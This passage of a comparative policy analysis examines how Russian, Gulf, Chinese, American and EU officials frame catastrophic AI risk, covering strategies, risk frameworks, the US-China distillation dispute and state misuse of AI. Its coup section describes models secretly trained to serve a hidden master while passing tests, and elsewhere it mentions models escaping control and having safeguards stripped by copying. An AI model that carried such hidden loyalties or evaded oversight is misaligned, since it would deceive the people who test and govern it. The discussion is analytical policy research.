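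None of these accounts mentions loss of control or recursive self-improvement. News agencies can miss a passing remark, but they published separate stories on nuclear power stations and bank loans, so they are unlikely to have ignored a warning that AI might escape human control. In the same speech, Putin said that Russia should decide for itself on the "safety, quality and behavior" of its models. Rules on behaviour could one day cover deception or self-copying, but so far the emphasis is on Russia setting the rules itself.

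Putin opposed "excessive prohibitions", arguing that blocking technologies "just cannot be done". He had told Carlson much the same, but this time he didn't mention the treaty. *Izvestia* (2026) reports that he also proposed updating the national strategy and extending it to 2036. According to Haberler, he now said that owning AI does not guarantee ruling the world, in effect withdrawing his 2017 remark. Trump had told the UN nearly the opposite two months earlier.

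### Generals, spies and a banker

In February 2026, Putin created a presidential commission whose responsibilities include the dangers of AI. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he had called in November 2025 for a task force to coordinate work on Russian models. The existing centre under the digital ministry lacked the administrative weight to manage the industry, according to a note by the law firm KKMP, *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025).

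*Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard*, from the exiled independent Russian news outlet Meduza, lists the body's members. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's staff, lead it. Its members include Alexander Bortnikov, director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), and Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, who both also sit on Russia's Security Council. Other members include Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide who used to be Putin's bodyguard; three economic and digital ministers; Sber's chief executive German Gref; and a former executive of the technology company Yandex.

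The commission coordinates ministries, regions and the central bank. It must also analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them. This mandate is broad enough to include loss of control, but the commission's membership suggests a focus on other risks. The FSB catches spies, saboteurs and dissidents, so its director will probably look for threats posed by people. Gref would be assessing risks from products that his own bank sells. Nobody on Meduza's list is known for research on AI safety.

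Officials had already begun to treat AI law as a security matter. In December 2024 the parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, adopted non-binding recommendations on AI and robotics legislation "for the purpose of ensuring national security". Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house, signed them as the assembly's chairman.

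### The ethics code and other voices

The most interesting exception is the AI Ethics Code of October 2021. An alliance of large companies, including Sber and Yandex, wrote it with help from government bodies, and signing is voluntary. The code covers only civilian AI and deals mostly with discrimination, data and responsibility, but one clause is headed "control of recursive self-improvement". It says that signatories should work together to find and check information about ways strong AI might be created and to prevent the threats it could pose, and that the state should control the use of strong AI.

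Russian officials and the country's leading AI developer therefore knew of the idea two years before the Bletchley summit, since it appears in a text that officials helped to write. The idea did not move beyond that voluntary document. The clause also gives no method for controlling a self-improving system, and it rests on the assumption that the state could control one if companies could not.

| | National strategy (2019, amended 2024) | Ethics code (2021) | Putin's speech (November 2026) |
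|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Falling behind; loss of access to technology; vague "negative consequences" | Self-improving and strong AI, among many everyday harms | Shutdown from abroad, foreign values, cyberattacks |
| Who or what causes it? | Dominant companies and, since 2024, "unfriendly countries" | The technology and those who develop it | Foreign suppliers and people who misuse AI |
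| What must be protected? | Sovereignty, the economy, citizens' rights | People and their rights | The state, infrastructure, citizens and businesses |
| What is the remedy? | Research, Russian technology, light regulation | Cooperation between developers; state control of strong AI | Russian models and Russian safety requirements |
| How binding is it? | A decree, which binds officials | Voluntary | No legal force of its own |

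Sber's leaders sometimes contradict Putin, but about financial matters. On the day Putin warned about the banks, *Kommersant* reported that Gref had ruled out a financial crisis caused by an AI bubble.

Alexey Turchin is the best known of a few Russian scholars who have worked on extinction for years. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he wrote with the American engineer David Denkenberger, lists several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and sorts them by stage: before an AI begins to improve itself, while it is escaping confinement, and after it has taken power. They argue that different dangers dominate at each stage and that some don't require superintelligence. The paper appeared in English in an international journal, and there is no sign that it influenced the strategy. China's 2024 framework, by contrast,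 reflects concerns that the country's leading safety researchers also held.

### Doctrine or distance?

Russian companies are far behind the frontier, which could explain the silence. The 2019 strategy called for Russian microprocessors as fast and efficient as foreign ones by 2024. The version amended in 2024 listed shortages of computing capacity, skilled staff and innovative research. It put the sector's sales of AI services at 12 billion roubles (about $131 million) in 2022 and set a target of 60 billion for 2030. Even 60 billion roubles would not pay for one of the large data centres American companies are building. *The Kremlin* (2026), from the Indian think tank Gateway House, counts 38 Russian AI companies and mentions sanctions and the departure of specialists after the invasion.

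The Russian government has less reason than the American government to fear its own AI laboratories. The incidents that changed how officials in Washington talk about AI risk happened inside American companies, and American officials had to answer for them. Russian officials have not had to answer for anything comparable.

But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the ethics code addressed recursive self-improvement in 2021, when Russia was no closer to achieving it. An escaped American model could attack Russian networks as easily as any others. Putin is also informed about AI. In November 2025 he received a 90-minute briefing that compared AI development across the world, according to Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025). It is not known what the briefers said about safety.

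Doctrine explains more of the pattern. Technological sovereignty was a principle of the strategy before the sanctions, and it gives officials a ready response to each new development in AI, which is to build it in Russia. That response addresses the loss of foreign suppliers and chatbots that express foreign views, but not a Russian model that deceives its Russian developers, so officials who think in these terms have little reason to raise that risk. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a country that led in AI would depend less on other countries and might worry less about them.

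Russia's isolation may also matter. It did not attend the Bletchley summit, so its diplomats never had to negotiate the declaration's wording on control or defend that wording at home. They do take part in talks on autonomous weapons, where they have resisted binding rules.

The strategy to 2036 should help to settle whether Russia has left loss of control out of its AI strategy because its models are behind. It will be the first Russian AI strategy written since the break-ins of 2026. If it includes loss of control while Russian models are still behind, then the lag does not explain the earlier omission. If it leaves loss of control out again, the next place to look will be the commission's work on "key risks and threats".

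## What do Gulf governments say about general AI and its risks?

Official texts from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar deal mostly with growth, ethics and cybersecurity. Saudi Arabia treats general AI mainly as an opportunity. The most direct official comment on catastrophe comes from the UAE's AI minister, who thinks people exaggerate the danger. All three countries depend on foreign AI, as Russia does, but they have chosen to host, finance and buy American technology, while Putin wants to build everything in Russia.

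### Hosts, investors and importers

The three states have plenty of the cheap energy, land and money that data centres need, but they do not make advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, and since 2023 exporters have needed an American licence to send them to the Gulf.

The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025 during a visit by Trump. Its capacity is almost as much as the UAE's nuclear power station can generate. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. Six months later, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

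Gulf states also own shares in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Humain has invested in xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. As the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed should be judging whether AI threatens the country, but he has also chaired G42 and MGX, which profit from it.

Gulf governments have some power over AI, since they can cut off the electricity to a data centre on their territory, whoever owns the model running there. But Washington can stop the supply of chips, and shareholders may lose money if a developer halts training. A Gulf minister who called for a pause would be going against the interests of the country's chip suppliers, its data-centre tenants and its own investments.

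### What the UAE has published

In October 2017 the UAE launched an AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. The government's summary, *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, lists aims including better government services, first place in AI investment and a valuable new market. The longer *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* has eight objectives, and the first is to "build a reputation as an AI destination", which makes warnings about AI's risks unlikely in the document.

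Two texts from 2024 are better evidence, because officials wrote them after the Bletchley summit. The first is the UAE Government's *UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a "guiding framework" of 12 principles published in July. The safety principle encourages "modifying or removing systems that pose risks". Another principle calls for human oversight to correct errors and biases, which assumes that the system accepts correction. The tenth, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", is a single sentence about well-being, human security and fundamental rights, and it does not suggest that AI might be hostile. The charter does not mention general AI, superintelligence or loss of control, and it sets no penalties.

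The second text, the UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), covers foreign policy. It supports international rules to hold countries accountable for "AI tools intended to harm or destabilize nations". The word "intended" limits the rule to hostile states, so a laboratory that accidentally lost control of a model would not break it. The document also calls for "checkpoints" inside AI tools so that governments could verify that developers respect ethical standards. These could in principle catch a model that deceives its developers, but the document does not explain how they would work.

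The policy's safety section is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It opens with a commitment to AI "security" and cites the country's Cybersecurity Council as evidence. Cabral (2024), in *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*, lists the sixth principle as "security", but the government's English text uses "safety". Like the charter, the policy never mentions general AI or loss of control.

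The Cabinet's approval in October 2024 gives the policy more weight than the charter, but the policy guides diplomats and creates no duties for companies. Al Olama presented the policy as a matter of influence, saying in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024) that the UAE was helping to set the standards that would guide AI's development.

### Al Olama against the pessimists

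Al Olama went further than these documents in an October 2026 interview with CNBC, where he addressed catastrophe directly. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported the interview under the headline *الإمارات لن تضغط مكابح الذكاء الاصناعي* ("The UAE Will Not Hit the Brakes on AI"). He described the UAE's attitude as "cautious optimism" and said the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards extreme pessimism. Asked about recent leaks and breaches at AI laboratories, he said people greatly overestimate what AI systems can do. He accepted that AI poses risks but ruled out scenarios of bleak destruction.

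A few weeks after Amodei and other company heads called for slower development, Al Olama said the UAE would never ask companies to stop. He argued that calling themselves "laboratories" makes the companies sound like charities working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. In his view, the real question is how to hold them accountable rather than whether the technology is dangerous.

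He is right to call the word "laboratory" flattering and to want accountability. But the two questions depend on each other, because a regulator cannot decide what a company must answer for, or how much insurance it should carry, without a view of what its systems might do. Accountability also usually comes after the harm, and Trump's reliance on criminal law has the same weakness.

Al Olama added that the UAE's light, "proactive" rules keep the technology from getting out of control or spreading misinformation. This is the closest an Emirati official comes to discussing loss of control, and he describes the problem as already solved. Neither the charter nor the 2024 policy contains a test, threshold or penalty that could support his claim.

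The UAE's AI minister is much less relaxed about weapons. A week later he said that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, as Christou (2026) reports in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*. He therefore accepts that AI could cause catastrophes if states arm it, which is consistent with the 2024 policy. In July he had told a UN meeting that people could avoid "tyrannical" AI and that access to technology and infrastructure must take priority, according to Combs (2026) in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*.

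G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described the economic ambition behind this at a conference in Dubai on 26 October, saying that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. Abigael (2026) reports in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* that Al Olama warned the same conference of disruption to the public and private sectors.

### General AI as a Saudi goal

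In February 2025, Mohammed Alotaibi, the acting head of Saudi Arabia's state research authority, named developing general AI by 2050 as one of three "moonshot" goals, according to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*. The others are five AI-powered cities by 2040 and a large quantum computer by 2045. Russia's strategy also makes general AI a research goal, but without a deadline.

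The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which both regulates and promotes AI, has published a study on how to govern general AI. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence* reports that SDAIA presents general AI first as an opportunity for automation, growth and scientific discovery. In the study, SDAIA also raises concerns about rapid progress without adequate regulation, and calls for governments to coordinate because no country has rules specifically for general AI. It distinguishes general AI from superintelligence.

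Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Study Highlights the Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* adds that some of the experts cited expect progress on general AI by 2030, while others expect it between 2040 and 2060. If the first group is right, foreign companies will reach the Saudi goal twenty years early, and the kingdom will have to govern general AI long before it can build its own.

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Arab National Security*, a much darker text that also came out of Riyadh, El-Adawy (2023) warned of human extinction, machines that people cannot control and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. One of his examples is a robotic soldier that may set its own subgoals, so nobody could be sure how it would deal with an unexpected obstacle between it and its target. He also expected the United States, China and Russia to build rival superintelligences, each with its maker's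 worldview, whose conflicts could harm the Arab world.

Naif Arab University for Security Sciences, which serves the Arab interior ministries, published El-Adawy's paper, but the paper is an academic's advice and not Saudi policy. He wrote that most Arab security practitioners regarded superintelligence as "distant and abstract". Much of the paper concerns dependence on Western companies and the values in their models. Although El-Adawy was the most alarmed author in Riyadh, his first recommendation was to invest in computing infrastructure.

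### How the Saudi risk framework scores a catastrophe

SDAIA's most detailed text is a national framework for managing AI risk. It is dated April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* gives 14 July as the date of adoption. The framework covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom, but the law firm Gowling WLG, in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, describes it as a flexible guide that sets no rules for testing models. The firm expects it to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability.

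The Saudi list of risks includes "loss of human control", though probably not in the sense safety researchers use. The list groups it with over-reliance and excessive trust in a category on how people interact with machines, which suggests that it refers to people handing over their decisions rather than a system taking them. The list's seven categories closely match those of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024. The repository also puts people's loss of autonomy in its category on interaction, and it puts AI that pursues its own goals under system safety. The Saudi equivalent of the system safety category includes systems "doing things [they were] not meant to", in Gowling WLG's summary, and risks from several systems acting together.

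An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, then multiplies the two. A score of 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and only 16 is catastrophic. The lowest likelihood rating covers anything with less than a 1% chance per year. A disaster with the highest impact rating and a 0.9% chance per year therefore scores 4, or medium, although its chance of happening within ten years is almost 9%. The framework's example is a language model that helps civil servants draft reports, and all eight risks in it are also rated medium.

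The scale also groups very different harms under its highest impact rating, 4. That rating covers threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data, so a leaked database and the death of millions could receive the same score. This matters little for the decisions the method suits, such as a hospital choosing software. But it would badly mislead a government that used the same table to decide whether to host a model capable of escaping control.

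SDAIA's officials recognise that advanced AI is hard to manage because its risks can emerge unexpectedly, change over time and be difficult to explain, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*. They concluded that organisations should keep monitoring their systems, whereas Qing Yuan, who made a similar observation in *Qiushi*, concluded that AI might threaten human survival.

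Other Saudi agencies take a more conventional approach to AI. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) treat it as a source of cyber risk. The communications regulator's July 2026 guide for technology firms, *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* ("Awareness Guide to AI Adoption in Technology Companies"), is explicitly non-binding and is meant to help firms adopt AI. According to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI*, SDAIA's report on AI agents, the systems whose escapes alarmed von der Leyen, includes a roadmap for introducing them faster.

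### Qatar

Qatar's 2019 national AI strategy covers education, access to data, employment, business, research and ethics. Its cybersecurity agency has issued guidelines on using AI securely. In 2023, Elmagarmid, Chauhan and colleagues proposed a wider system of governance in *إطار لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي في قطر* ("A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar"), but their proposal is not government policy.

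The Gulf's AI rules with the most legal force come from Qatar's central bank, which since September 2024 has required banks and other firms it licenses to get its approval for high-risk AI systems. A bank regulator has no reason to discuss superintelligence, so these rules are poor evidence of what Qatar's government thinks about it. Qatar did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration, though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did.

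| | UAE policy (2024) | Al Olama (October 2026) | Saudi risk framework (2026) | Qatar's central bank rules (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Hostile use of AI, cyberattacks, bias | Pessimism that blocks progress; autonomous weapons | Seven kinds of harm, from bias to unintended behaviour | Harm to customers and to financial stability |
| Who or what causes it? | States that build harmful tools | Companies that escape responsibility; armed states | Poor data, flawed design, users, weak controls | Firms that supervise their AI badly |
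| What must be protected? | Nations, society and personal data | Innovation and the public | People, organisations and society | Customers and the financial system |
| What is the remedy? | International rules and checkpoints | Accountability, light rules, agreement between major powers | Scoring, safeguards and monitoring | Official approval and human oversight |
| How binding is it? | Guides the government | Not at all | Guidance for all organisations | Binds licensed firms |

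*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compared the strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and described their approach as "soft regulation", which relies more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding law. The central bank is an exception to this approach.

### Why so little about catastrophe?

Optimism helps attract investors, and Gulf officials manage their message carefully. After the Saudi Cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, SDAIA issued guidelines with key messages for different parts of society, according to Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Issues AI 2026 Guidelines to Strengthen National Alignment*. While the Saudi risk framework was still a draft, the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, told US firms that the consultation was a chance to shape the kingdom's rules. Al Olama's remarks fit this explanation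 well. He speaks of catastrophe when discussing weapons, which doesn't hurt the UAE's data centre business, but dismisses it when discussing the companies that rent those data centres.

Gulf governments may also leave the problem to others. According to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, SDAIA helped prepare that report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, for the second year running. A state that hosts OpenAI's models might expect OpenAI and the US government to test them. But no official has said so, and this would not explain how Gulf states treat the models they build themselves. In its 2024 policy, the UAE celebrates releasing its Falcon model as open source, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

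The age of these documents explains less. The UAE's charter and policy and the text of the Saudi framework predate the break-ins of July 2026, but China's Framework 1.0, which discusses AI that copies itself and seeks power, dates from September 2024, the same month as the Emirati policy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had both endorsed Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm ten months earlier. When Al Olama was interviewed in October 2026, he knew about the break-ins and thought people were making too much of them.

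## Who or what does each government cast as the threat?

Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, sees little to fear from AI itself. Officials elsewhere usually blame someone, and the table compares whom they blame. "Central" means the threat shapes much of a government's AI policy, "present" means at least one official text names it, and "absent" means the main texts do not. Each cell names the document used to assign the mark. The American row covers the current administration, and the Gulf row combines three governments.

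| | The machine | Criminal or terrorist user | Rival state | Private company | Foreign values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Present: Framework 2.0 (2025) | Central: Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Central: Xi's Shanghai speech (2026) | Present: Chen Yixin's article (2026) | Central: Chen Yixin's article (2026) |
| United States | Present: White House Accord (2026) | Central: Order 14409 (2026) | Central: Action Plan (2025) | Present: Trump's directive on military AI (June 2026) | Present: Action Plan (2025) |
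| EU | Present: Code of Practice (2025) | Present: Code of Practice (2025) | Present: State of the Union speech (2025) | Central: AI Act (2024) | Absent: AI Act (2024) |
| Russia | Present: AI Ethics Code (2021) | Present: Putin's AI Journey speech (26 November 2026) | Central: national strategy (as amended in 2024) | Present: national strategy (2019) | Central: Putin's AI Journey speech (26 November 2026) |
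| Gulf states | Present: Saudi risk framework (2026) | Present: UAE policy (2024) | Present: UAE policy (2024) | Present: Qatar's central bank rules (2024) | Absent: UAE policy (2024) |

### Shared threats and disputed ones

Every government names AI itself as a threat somewhere, but none treats it as the main one. Some of these ratings could easily change. Russia's depends on one clause in a voluntary code, and would become "absent" if only decrees counted. America's depends on an accord that its signatories can ignore. China's would rise to "central" if a reader gave the *Qiushi* article on human survival as much weight as a State Council plan. The EU's rating is the firmest, because the Commission can enforce the duty behind the Code.

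Criminals and terrorists also appear in every row, and governments can condemn them without offending one another. But officials disagree about who counts as malicious. The typical offender in Order 14409 breaks into computers. Chen, China's minister of state security, has a wider group in mind. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who use AI to spread political rumours directly threaten China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Two governments could therefore sign a pledge to fight malicious use but arrest different kinds of people.

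Fears about private companies also vary. European lawmakers worry about careless developers, and Russian officials about foreign suppliers. Chen worries that Chinese users will send sensitive data abroad through foreign products. In the Chinese text of his article, he adds that popular open-source agents, including one nicknamed "Lobster", could let outsiders control a device remotely.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June directive on military AI, prohibits any "commercial entity or adversary" from disabling these systems without approval. The same clause therefore covers both American suppliers and foreign enemies.

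Many of the marks reflect what each text protects. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company that endangers a job applicant counts as a threat. Chen wants to protect the political system, and he treats citizens partly as a weak point through which data leaks. The American directive protects soldiers, "the American way of life" and the constitutional chain of command. Putin wants to protect Russia's sovereignty and its citizens' values, so for him a foreign chatbot is dangerous even when it works perfectly. The Gulf texts mostly protect customers, organisations and growth, and have no central threat.

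The EU and the Gulf states are the only ones that do not cast foreign values as a threat. El-Adawy raised the subject as an academic in Riyadh, but the main Gulf policies do not take it up.

### The dispute over copied models

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials accused each other of abuses that both sides linked to safety. The dispute concerned distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own weaker model to produce similar answers. This does not require breaking into a server. The weaker model picks up the skills those answers demonstrate, but it learns to refuse a request for help making a nerve agent only if its makers train it to.

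American complaints go back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers that year saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the charge official in an April memo. He wrote that copying lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also complained that they could remove the mechanisms that keep a model ideologically neutral. Kratsios presents both losses as consequences of Chinese theft, though a safeguard against weapons is very different from a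 guarantee of political neutrality.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens from US AI models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They described which models each firm had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They also claimed that copying forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy (quoted by CyberScoop).

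The published volume can't establish that. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small amount of good material can teach a model a lot. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples generated with the help of its R1 model were enough to make much smaller models reason well. The claim is therefore plausible, but proving it would take evidence of how the firms used the copied answers.

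Beijing replied the next day with two arguments that are somewhat at odds. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson defended distillation as common and neutral, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the firms. Neither spokesperson addressed the fake accounts or the missing safeguards.

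Four days later, Chen listed monopoly as the fourth of six AI risks in his article. He wrote that certain countries use blacklists, export controls, technical standards and closed software to hold others back in the name of "safeguarding national security". None of the six risks is AI escaping human control. The second is cyberattack, and he cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI. He therefore considers American AI dangerous but also objects to American limits on the spread of AI. Washington's position has a similar tension, since its officials promote American AI abroad but fear what happens when rivals learn from it.

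Both complaints have some merit. Companies that open thousands of false accounts are breaking their suppliers' terms, and American export controls do restrict China's access to computing power. But each government responds to a question about dangerous technology by pointing to its rival's conduct. When American officials discuss what happens if a capable model spreads without safeguards, they say China stole it. Stopping distillation would not prevent a Chinese firm from releasing an equally unsafe model that it built without copying anyone. When Chinese officials discuss who will benefit from AI and who will be exposed to its dangers, they say America is hoarding it. Sharing chips fairly would not help anyone control the models that run on them.

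The Hugging Face break-in was framed in the same way. Meng Fanzhe, writing in *People's Daily* in August, used it to argue for open models. Several closed models had refused to analyse the attack code because of their safeguards, so the site's engineers finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. Its maker, Z.AI, was among the six firms that American agencies accused a month later. A model that will analyse malicious code can help both the victim of an attack and the next attacker, but Meng mentions only the help to victims and the American memo mentions only the help to attackers.

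Officials on each side also point to the other's armed forces. In NSPM-11, Trump says America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Chen lists AI in warfare as his sixth risk and cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example.

### The threat from the state itself

The table has no column for a government's own misuse of AI because few official texts treat it as a threat, though the EU has gone furthest in doing so. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited both public authorities and companies from giving people a social score that leads to unjustified treatment. It also bans using AI to infer a person's political opinions or religion from biometric data such as a face, or to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial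 recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

These bans have a large gap, because Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore run a system that the police may not. The exemption has some limits, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But somebody has to bring a case, which is difficult if the system is secret.

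Even where the exemption does not apply, the Act's limits depend heavily on enforcement, as Hungary shows. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes for which the Act allows live recognition. Critics said the law breached Article 5, but that depends partly on whether the police identify people live or from recordings.

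American national security agencies have some limits too. NSPM-11 bars them from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This implies that the government could misuse AI, but it still permits any surveillance that is already legal. Agency heads are responsible for their own agencies' compliance, and the memorandum gives citizens no right to sue over a violation. It also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes a framework that had banned specific uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

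Chen comes closest to the subject in his fifth risk, writing that opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice and that automated decisions make it hard to hold anyone responsible. He presents this as a problem for the state to manage. Cowhig notes that the State Council's "AI Plus" plan promotes AI in public safety and law enforcement. China's 2023 rules on generative AI clearly protect the state from the technology by forbidding content that incites people to subvert state power, but they offer citizens much less clear protection from the state.

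Russia's ethics code applies only to civilian AI. In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. In the UAE, residents can invoke the 2021 data protection law against a shop over its cameras, but the law exempts government bodies that handle personal data, including the police.

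### Could AI help a small group take or keep power?

Some researchers think the danger from governments and companies goes well beyond surveillance. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament, many held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end it. Autocrats also depend on people who can turn against them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of autocrats who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War were removed by insiders. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police, censors and civil servants, a ruler would depend on far fewer people.

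Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could make a seizure of power easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader personally, whatever the law says.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at a developer trains a model to serve them covertly. The model passes its tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it acts for its real master at the decisive moment.
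- **Exclusive access.** A few people control a model far better than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons before others catch up.

A company executive could attempt the second or third as easily as a president could. None of the three requires AI to escape control, so all three are compatible with Xi's promise to keep AI "always under human control." Better methods for making AI obey could even increase the danger, which comes from AI obeying the wrong person.

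In an autocracy, the group already has power, and AI would help it stay in power. Some evidence suggests this has begun. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. The firms that won the contracts then developed more new software, so repression and innovation supported each other. This evidence concerns street protest, however, and most overthrown autocrats are removed by members of their own regime.

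One objection is that a coup still requires physical force. A language model cannot occupy a television station, and until robots can replace soldiers in large numbers, a plotter needs people who may change their minds. Data centres also need engineers and electricity. A sudden coup by AI alone is therefore unlikely for now. The objection applies less to a leader who already commands an army and only needs AI to watch the officers.

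Others expect competition to prevent a monopoly. If several companies and states have similar models, a parliament or a rival ministry can use AI to detect a plot. That works only while the gap between models stays small, and a developer may have its strongest model for months before outsiders can use it. Secret loyalties are harder to counter because competitors would first have to discover them.

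AI may also serve autocrats badly. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a system trained on censored data and answers from frightened people will reinforce a ruler's existing beliefs. The ruler would then make worse decisions, though these do not always shorten a dictatorship. A more practical worry is that the people who maintain the models could betray the ruler, as palace guards used to. Party leaders in Beijing therefore have selfish reasons to test for hidden loyalties, even if they have no interest in limiting their own power.

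The hardest objection to the remedy is that a government strong enough to stop a company from seizing power with AI may be strong enough to seize power itself. NSPM-11's rule on suppliers keeps a company's chief executive from vetoing the decisions of elected leaders, but it would also stop a supplier from switching off a model that a president was using illegally. To keep either side from having sole control, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to check them for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the most capable models. Governments could adopt these measures without agreeing on whether superintelligence is near, but the officials who would have to adopt them are among the people the measures are meant to restrain.

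## Does regime type predict how a government frames the risk?

Regime type predicts rather little about how a government frames catastrophic AI risk. Officials in China and the EU both write about AI escaping human control, while those in Russia and the Gulf states, which are about as autocratic as China, barely mention it. The White House warned of it in 2023, dropped the subject in 2025 and partly returned to it in 2026. The kind of official who wrote a text and whether the government has a leading AI developer under its jurisdiction both seem to matter more. But five governments are too few to prove any of this, and most of the larger studies measured something else.

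### Three hypotheses that could fail

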